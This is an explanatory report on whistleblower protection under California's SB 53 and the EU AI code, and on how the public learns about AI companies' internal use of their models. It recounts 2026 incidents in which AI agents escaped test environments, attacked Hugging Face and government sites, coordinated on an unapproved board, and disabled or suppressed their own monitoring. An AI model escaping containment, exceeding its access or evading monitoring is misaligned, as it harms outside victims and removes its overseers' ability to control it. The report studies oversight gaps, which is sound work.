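# Whistleblower protection and what outsiders can learn about AI companies' internal use of their models

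## Why would outsiders need insiders to learn how AI companies use their own models?

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing people for reporting danger or wrongdoing at work. Lawmakers have recently extended it to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has protected some of their employees since 1 January 2026. The European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since 2 August 2026.

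Supporters of whistleblower protection laws often argue that AI companies use their newest models internally, before releasing them or without ever releasing them, and that hardly anyone outside can observe this use. If something goes wrong, they say, the public will learn of it only from an employee.

### What internal use is

Internal use, which researchers usually call internal deployment, means running a model for real work inside the company that built it, without offering it to outsiders. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish it from release and also from development, when a model is not yet operational.

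Suppose a company has just trained a coding model and has not yet released it to customers. Engineers connect it to the company's code and computing cluster and ask it to speed up the software that will train the next model. The model rewrites part of that software, times a test run and tries again, perhaps for hours, and the company uses the best version to train the next model. Anthropic tests each model it releases on a small version of this task. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it develops its models, Claude Opus 4 made the test code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

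AI companies often run models internally with fewer restraints than the versions customers get. They train public models to refuse harmful requests and put content filters around them, but for their own research they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They also give internal models wider access. Kwon and Casper list read access to proprietary code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs and connections to other AI systems, and write that outside customers never get any of these. Anthropic describes a case that gives an idea of how much access it allows a model to have to its training systems. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested settings one at a time on the running jobs and found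 the fault in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected the work to take two to three days.

When only employees use a model, only they can notice its faults. A public product gets wider scrutiny, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own.

Figures on how much AI companies use their own models come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

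These numbers do not separate models on sale from models that Anthropic had kept to itself, so they cover more than internal use in the strict sense, which includes only the unreleased models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think the strict sense is too narrow. They would count any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or running safety evaluations, even if customers can also use it. For example, they quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Their broader definition seems right for assessing risk, but the distinction between released and unreleased models still matters for what outsiders can learn, because anyone can test a model that is on sale.

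### What the law already sends outsiders

Lawmakers have also provided channels other than employees. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one if it also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the bill's duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading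 the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must follow the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Readers can learn the company's procedures from the framework, but the company need not name the models it uses internally or describe their tasks, and it may redact trade secrets. The company also has to describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that the statute doesn't define "extensively".

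Under SB 53, the company must publish a transparency report with each new model it deploys. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, so the company doesn't have to publish this report for a model it only uses internally.

A large frontier developer must separately send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. Companies file these summaries through a confidential portal on OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries address internal use more directly than anything else the law requires, but the public will not be able to read them. They are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. An amendment to the bill removed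 risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, according to a September 2025 legislative analysis by the California Assembly.

Kwon and Casper object that OES itself receives only the company's summary, without the evaluation data, methods or incident logs behind it, and cannot independently check it. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable under the circumstances. This rule is useful, but it still depends on someone finding the false statement.

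When something has already gone wrong, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.)
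- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The reporting form must record whether the incident was associated with internal use. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the Assembly's analysis shows that this was a choice, since amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that advocates of tighter regulation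 wanted a lower threshold. The article describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise, which omits the fourth kind, a model deceiving the company. This kind requires no harm and fits internal use best, but a company can report the deception only if it detects it.

The public will see little of these reports either. From 2027, OES must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form.

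In the EU, the corresponding duties are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter; Meta declined to sign. Signatories write a safety framework and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

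The code requires incident reporting throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it. But signatories owe the AI Office a detailed model report, with evaluation results and a description of capabilities, only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a model used only internally, the office mainly receives the framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description", and that it is untested whether the AI Act covers such a model at all. Once a model goes on sale, its report must describe how the company has used it, including to develop other models. The AI Office may therefore learn about a period of internal use only after it has ended.

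Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what a company should disclose about the models it uses internally. They would ask what tasks the models do, how long they typically run without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how the company has tested whether a model can fool its monitors. A regulator who read every document described above might still be unable to answer most of these questions.

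California may narrow some of the gaps. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel proposed cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

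### Asking about a system that nobody outside has heard of

Kwon and Casper call the problem behind these omissions information asymmetry. Regulators normally establish that an activity falls under their authority, then demand information about it, judge whether it complies, and enforce the rules if it does not. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal use, this process breaks down at the first step. To establish that the law covers a system, a regulator needs to know how much computing went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for, but the regulator cannot demand that information until it has established that the law covers the system.

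Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would take effect only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful model internally for years in breach of the bill, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, partly addresses this by making large developers register with the state, but the register will list only the companies, not the systems they run. Kwon and Casper contrast this with older industries. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring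 data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before they begin testing.

This circularity is weaker for the best-known companies. California officials already know that OpenAI and Anthropic train very large models, and SB 53's duties bind a developer whether or not a regulator asks. The argument is stronger for internal use, because the state does not know which models these companies are running, what permissions the models have, or what work they are used for.

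Kwon and Casper also write that internal deployment generates no outside signals, which is too strong if taken literally. Anthropic published its coding figures. Charnock and colleagues recount that the company also let a METR researcher, David Rein, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and that he found several new vulnerabilities. But both disclosures happened because Anthropic agreed to them, which is consistent with Kwon and Casper's own statement that information flows outward "only when companies choose to disclose". Outsiders still lack a source that the company does not control.

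### The claim that insiders are that source

The strongest case for relying on employees goes like this. Internal use leaves no trace outside the company unless the company permits one or an accident makes it public. The company writes every document the law requires about that use, and no regulator can verify those documents or ask about a system it does not know exists. The people who work with the models are therefore the only informed people who can speak without management's consent, and protecting them is the main way for the public to learn of unsafe internal use.

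Kwon and Casper come close to this claim. They call whistleblower protections essential because penalties work only if someone detects violations, and "internal observers may be the only reliable source of information about violations". They only say this may be true, and they are discussing violations rather than internal use in general. They also describe whistleblower protection as valuable but structurally limited. An insider has to recognise a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept a career risk that legal protection does not remove. A regulator who receives a report still doesn't know what normal operations look like, and so can't judge the report against them. The two passages are compatible, because insiders may be the only source available even if they are a poor one.

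*Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) argues that, with federal oversight in retreat, people who work in the industry "may now be the only ones left" who can bring the dangers of AI to light. It was written in August 2025, before SB 53 became law and before any regulator received summaries of internal use. As evidence, it cites a 2007 National Whistleblower Center report in which whistleblowers had detected 43% of fraud cases in private corporations and professional auditors 19%. Insiders can therefore detect more than official checkers, but the comparison applies only partly to AI, because an accountant can recognize a false invoice more easily than an engineer can tell what a model's odd behavior means. More than half of the fraud cases also came to light without a whistleblower.

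The idea that outsiders need insiders goes back at least to 2024, when people who had worked at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". According to Cortese and colleagues, the letter argued that employees are often the only ones with access to practices hidden inside the companies, and it called on the companies to protect them voluntarily. A non-binding resolution that New Jersey's Assembly passed in January 2025 similarly described employees as "among the few individuals capable of holding the companies accountable" where government oversight is absent.

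California's lawmakers took up a more modest version of this claim, treating insiders as one source among several. In March 2025, the state's expert group on frontier models released a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. CalMatters reported that the draft advised lawmakers to consider whistleblower protections, independent evaluation of advanced models, and a possible system for telling the government when companies develop dangerous capabilities. The Legislature cited the finished report in SB 53, and in its findings called whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". There are specific reasons to doubt the stronger claim that insiders are the main source.

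An employee may see only a small part of what a company's models do, especially as the models take over work that people used to do together. The law protects only reports that meet certain thresholds, and a reasonable worry about internal use can fall short of them. A company may also retaliate despite the law, and a court remedy may come too late to save the whistleblower's career.

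## How has unsafe internal AI use come to light so far?

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company's systems. Over the next four months, the public heard of many more incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Where it is known who disclosed an incident first, it was usually a victim or the AI company. If employees are the main source of knowledge about how AI companies use their own models, they should have been the first to reveal at least some of these incidents. But almost all of the incidents happened in tests or training runs, and only one clearly involves models doing everyday work for the company that built them.

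### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on these models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models and code. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

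Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and on 21 July it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public therefore learned whose agents were behind the attack from OpenAI, eight days after it ended.

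OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, nobody at OpenAI could have reported the attack while it was happening. But California is now suing the company, and the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources.

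Whistleblower protection could have helped only if someone at OpenAI noticed the signs. If someone did and the company carried on regardless, an employee had something to report before Hugging Face came to any harm. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). NPR doesn't say when the researchers formed this view. If they held it before July, they knew of a weakness that Hugging Face could not have known about, even though they knew nothing of the attack.

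METR, the evaluation organisation, then investigated with access from OpenAI and published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

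Hugging Face could not have worked most of this out from its own servers, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. METR could read those records only because OpenAI agreed, just as Anthropic had agreed to let a METR researcher attack its monitoring systems. Under this arrangement, an outside evaluator can explain an incident very well, but only once someone knows it has happened.

### What companies and newspapers disclosed afterwards

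The attack prompted OpenAI to look for others. In October, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was continuing a broader review of its models' activity, had notified affected organisations and had published its findings, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). NPR reports that OpenAI and outside researchers found more cases of agents using websites or communicating with each other online in ways OpenAI had not intended. Outsiders can sometimes find such cases because an agent that gets onto the internet leaves traces on systems its developer doesn't own.

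One of these cases came before the Hugging Face attack. In June, OpenAI's models got into non-public data on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't learn of the access until August, so for roughly two months, here too, an employee would have had nothing to report. BBC News and the *New York Times* reported on the case on 23 September, around three months after the event.

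The dates of the two news reports come from a lawsuit that four nonprofit organisations brought on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

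The nonprofits take these cases from the press, and their footnotes contain little about the reporters' sources. ABC News cited officials for the Philadelphia case, and Reuters cited Axios for the Georgia case. Both cases involved Anthropic's models. The complaint's introduction leaves unclear whether Anthropic or one of its customers was running the agents, so these two cases may not involve internal use at all.

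Anthropic disclosed several incidents itself. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it said that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest incident may have been unknown to the public for more than three months. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). NPR reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

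These companies deserve credit for coming forward, but the timing suggests that Hugging Face's disclosure contributed to their decision. A company that finds an old breach in its records has more reason to announce it when journalists and state prosecutors are already asking about breaches. Counting who first disclosed each incident therefore probably understates how much the public learned because one victim, Hugging Face, came forward.

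Google, by contrast, confirmed an incident after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on it. The *New York Times* separately reported that OpenAI's staff had concerns about the company's security. Of all the disclosures, this one comes closest to the kind that whistleblower laws are meant to encourage, because the knowledge belonged to employees and concerned conditions inside the company rather than an attack that an outsider had already noticed. It also shows why insiders' contributions are difficult to count, since readers usually can't tell whether a newspaper's information first came from an employee, a company spokesperson or someone the company had warned.

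Some employees have spoken under their own names. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* covers a June 2026 lawsuit by a man who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in Grok, its public chatbot. Because his concerns were about a public product, outsiders can learn little about internal use from the suit. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) links to a video about testimony in which someone CBS calls an "Anthropic whistleblower" repeated a warning about AI.

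Such warnings have influenced officials. In September, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, citing recent reports of incidents and "warnings from insiders" that the pace of AI development was becoming dangerous (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Warnings like these show the public how people close to the work judge the risk, but they don't identify which model did what, or when, and a regulator needs those facts to open a case.

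### What California found out by asking

State governments mostly reacted to what others had revealed. After the Hugging Face attack became public, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena (a legally binding demand for information) at the start of October, and sued on 16 November.

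The lawsuit revealed that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction doesn't define losing control, so a case might be anything from an agent briefly reaching an off-limits website to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

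Even so, this is the best evidence in the record for relying on insiders. OpenAI had counted more than 80 incidents, only some of which were known outside the company, so at least some employees must have had information that the public lacked. But the public learned the number from a prosecutor, who obtained it from the company and published it, and not from the confidential incident reports that SB 53 requires.

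Bonta's questions got him little beyond the number. His office alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will keep sharing information. If Bonta's account is right, an employee could greatly help an investigation like this without revealing a new incident, by telling the office which records exist and what to ask for. When the office announced the October subpoena, it invited anyone with information about such incidents to get in touch, but it has not said whether any employee did.

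Bonta's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He did not bring the suit under SB 53, and the complaint's introduction does not mention that law. The introduction accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies, and testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. The headline and summary of his office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describe the case the same way.

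California could argue within its existing Unfair Competition Law claim that OpenAI also broke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other statutes make unlawful. It is an open question whether the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. But the state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these orders could matter more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

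The state's complaint draws on reports that include OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR. Its introduction relies on what OpenAI told the attorney general, what Hugging Face told OpenAI, and later discoveries by OpenAI and third parties. It quotes employees once, citing a warning by current and former OpenAI staff of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning is an argument for urgency and doesn't describe a particular incident.

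The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three people dismissed in October say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. If the state is right, some employees may have known of incidents and kept quiet. Their silence could explain part of the gap between the 80 cases and those already public, but not the Hugging Face and Australian cases if, as OpenAI says, the company itself found out late.

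### A complaint from published documents

Months earlier, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, said that the company was treating the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI had never done this at a launch before. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not applied safeguards that its own safety framework called for at this risk level. OpenAI disputed this.

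Anyone can make this sort of complaint without an insider's help, by comparing what a company promised in its framework with what it reported about a model. But if a model is used only internally, a campaign group would have no transparency report to compare with the framework unless the company volunteered one or an employee supplied the information.

### Who spoke first

The table below groups the episodes by the first known public source of each piece of information. The Hugging Face attack appears more than once because different sources revealed different parts of it.

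| First public source | What it revealed | Known part played by an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days after it ended. | None |
| Company | OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents, eight days after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed breaches that went back more than three months. Meta disclosed hacking by its systems. OpenAI reported in October that internally deployed agents had interfered with monitoring. | None beyond their normal work |
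| Outside evaluator | METR described how the agents had worked together, about six weeks after the attack. | None known; METR had OpenAI's permission |
| Journalist | The *Wall Street Journal* reported Google's incident. The *New York Times* reported security concerns among OpenAI's staff. The BBC and the *New York Times* reported the Australian case about three months after it happened. | The concerns came from staff; the origin of the other reports is unclear |
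| Campaign group | The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in the month of its release. | None needed, because the model was public |
| Government | California's attorney general published OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. | None known for the count |
| Employee | A former xAI engineer alleged safety problems with Grok. | He brought the lawsuit himself |

The employee row lists few cases, but that count is a minimum. Employees normally report to regulators in confidence, so if a regulator then acts, the public sees only the regulator's action. An employee's role can also stay hidden when they talk to a reporter anonymously or persuade managers to announce a problem before it leaks. Any of the other rows except the first could include a case that began in one of these ways. The Australian case is also in the journalists' row only because the earliest known accounts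 are news reports, which may rest on a statement by OpenAI or the Australian government.

Events that never became public matter most for the claim about insiders, but nobody outside can count them. OpenAI's figure gives some idea of how many there may be. Until November, the public knew of only some of the company's more than 80 cases, although it had been under unusually close scrutiny since July. The nonprofits' suit mentions reports that several developers were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous attacks and similar events. This is an allegation about cases still under investigation, and the numbers may include very minor ones.

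### Tests, training and everyday use

Most of the table covers incidents from testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, Anthropic's three breaches happened in tests, and OpenAI counted its 80 losses of control "during testing". These incidents mostly fall outside internal use as Kwon and Casper define it, because their definition excludes development. They are still relevant to internal use because a model that breaks out of a test might misbehave in the same way when it helps write the company's code. According to California's complaint, OpenAI also leaves out or removes some of the safeguards in its public models when it experiments with and trains them.

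But the incidents came to light for reasons that don't apply to everyday use. A company attacked by an agent has logs and a reason to complain, but when an agent does its work badly or deceptively on the developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it. Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment produces no signals visible from outside is wrong about escapes, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but it remains plausible for a model that stays inside. Even some of OpenAI's test incidents stayed inside. California alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, which no outside organisation would have noticed.

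The October case is the only one in the record that clearly concerns everyday internal use. According to the Associated Press, citing California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported discovering that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press does not say who at OpenAI noticed the problem, or how long the agents had been able to do this before anyone noticed.

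OpenAI disclosed a serious weakness in its own oversight and, as far as anyone outside can tell, no employee had to force it to. That counts against the strongest version of the claim that insiders are the main source of knowledge about internal use, though one case can't settle the question. The disclosure came less than three months after OpenAI's agents had made international news, while California was investigating the company, and a company under less pressure might have kept the weakness to itself. The agents in this case had attacked nobody who could complain, and METR or a reporter would have had no obvious reason to ask about them. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the public could have learned of the discovery only from an employee.

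## Whom does California's SB 53 protect, and where does a report go?

Before OpenAI announced in October that its internally deployed agents could disable their monitoring, at least some of its employees knew about the problem. If one of them had wanted to report it first, California law would have treated them differently depending on whether they were a safety researcher, a software engineer or a contractor, and on whom they told.

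### Two tiers of protection

When California passed SB 53, its Labor Code already protected whistleblowers in every industry. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law are protected even if they are mistaken. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, noted in 2025 that this section already covered people at AI companies. So a new statute that protected only reports of lawbreaking would probably be redundant.

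SB 53 helped ordinary employees mainly by placing new legal duties on AI companies, which gave employees more violations to report. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can now report a company for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, for failing to report a critical safety incident on time, or for not following its own frontier AI framework. The last is probably the most useful for reports about internal use, because the framework has to cover the risks of models that the company runs itself.

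This closed a gap that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, had described a few months earlier. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) warned that the law did not protect someone who reported a breach of a company's safety policy unless the company had given its staff an enforceable right to report it. A large frontier developer that violates its framework now breaks the law, so section 1102.5 applies.

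SB 53 also lets a smaller group, called covered employees, report some dangers even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial", threaten public health or safety, and result from a catastrophic risk. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), puts these rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, and they don't limit anyone's rights under the older section.

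| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| What they can report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53, or a danger from a catastrophic risk even if no law is broken |
| Whom they can tell in government | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | The California attorney general or a federal authority |
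| Whom they can tell at work | A superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation | A superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

Covered employees keep their rights under section 1102.5 as well, so they can choose whichever column suits the case.

### Who is a covered employee?

The statute defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It lists no job titles or departments, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide what the phrase means.

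Read broadly, SB 53's whistleblower protection could cover a large share of a company's staff. The Institute for Law & AI reasons that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk that an intruder gets access to the model weights, and a theft of weights can be a critical safety incident. This reading depends on which of SB 53's two definitions of a critical safety incident applies. For a company's reports to OES, unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In the whistleblower sections, it also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, which is a far more likely consequence of a theft. The whistleblower sections also apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

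Read narrowly, the phrase covers only the company's safety team, or only those members of the team who deal with catastrophic risk.

The text offers some support for both readings. SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include transparency. But it also mentions "employees who are not covered employees", so the Legislature expected some staff to fall outside the definition, and the present wording replaced a wider one. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are likely to be covered. That seems right, because companies spread the work of assessing, managing and addressing a risk over several teams. Still, the word "responsible" suggests that the risk has to be part of the person's job, not just something they know about.

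Suppose three people at a company learn that a model it uses internally has been switching off its monitor, and that this is dangerous but breaks no law. A safety researcher who tests models for this kind of behaviour is covered on either reading, but the narrowest reading would exclude her if she researched something else, such as bias. A security analyst who guards the model weights is covered only on the broad reading. A software engineer who uses the model to speed up training code is probably not covered on either reading, even though she may have been the first to notice the problem. She would have a stronger case for coverage if her duties included maintaining the monitor or responding to its alerts.

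The engineer and the analyst can still report the problem if they can connect it to a violation of law. For example, the company may have promised in its framework to suspend any model that tampers with its monitoring, and then left this one running. They would need to know the framework well enough to make that connection, and if they were wrong, they would have to show that their belief was reasonable.

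Employees may be able to find out whether their company considers them covered. A frontier developer must tell covered employees their rights. It can do this by displaying a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or by writing to each covered employee every year and making sure they acknowledge the letter. A company that sends letters has to list the employees it considers covered, so anyone who doesn't get one knows the company has left them out, although a court could disagree.

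SB 53's four types of critical safety incident determine which employees are covered. A separate rule determines what a covered employee can report, and it concerns dangers, which can exist before anyone is harmed. The San Francisco Public Press confuses the two in its December 2025 account of the bill's history, which reports that the final text protects whistleblowers for only four types of critical safety incident, three of which require that someone has already been hurt.

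### Who is left out, and how the bill became narrower

Contractors have no protection under either section. The San Francisco Public Press writes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and the Institute for Law & AI says that AI companies frequently hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that he counts as an employee, but he would have to risk reporting before he knew whether he was protected.

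SB 53 also would not protect outside evaluators against retaliation by a developer, either for making a report or for helping a government investigation. The developer could stop giving them access. METR's investigators would be unprotected even though they read OpenAI's internal records after the Hugging Face attack, and so probably learned more about that incident than most of OpenAI's staff.

The rules also apply only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. A researcher in the London office of a California company would have to rely on British law, even though they might work on the same model as colleagues in San Francisco. SB 53 also does not cover board members or relatives of a whistleblower. The Institute considers the exclusion of relatives a serious gap in the Bay Area, because spouses there often both work in AI. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts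 with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Employees who work on military or other government projects might therefore have less protection than their colleagues, depending on contracts that they may never have seen.

Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The March 2025 draft, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster; the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents came later. In June 2025 the governor's expert group recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

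Amendments made between 2 and 5 September then limited the new protection to employees whose responsibilities include critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing six days later, lists the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

It is not clear who asked for this change. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to say who had taken part. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that the change came from AI companies' worries about their trade secrets and reputations. He also thought that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly.

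The worry about trade secrets would be a good argument against letting contractors talk to the press, but it is a weaker one against letting them talk to the attorney general, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law. Legislators have already accepted this risk in other laws. According to a comparison by the San Francisco Public Press, the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways all protect contractors, and SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected them too.

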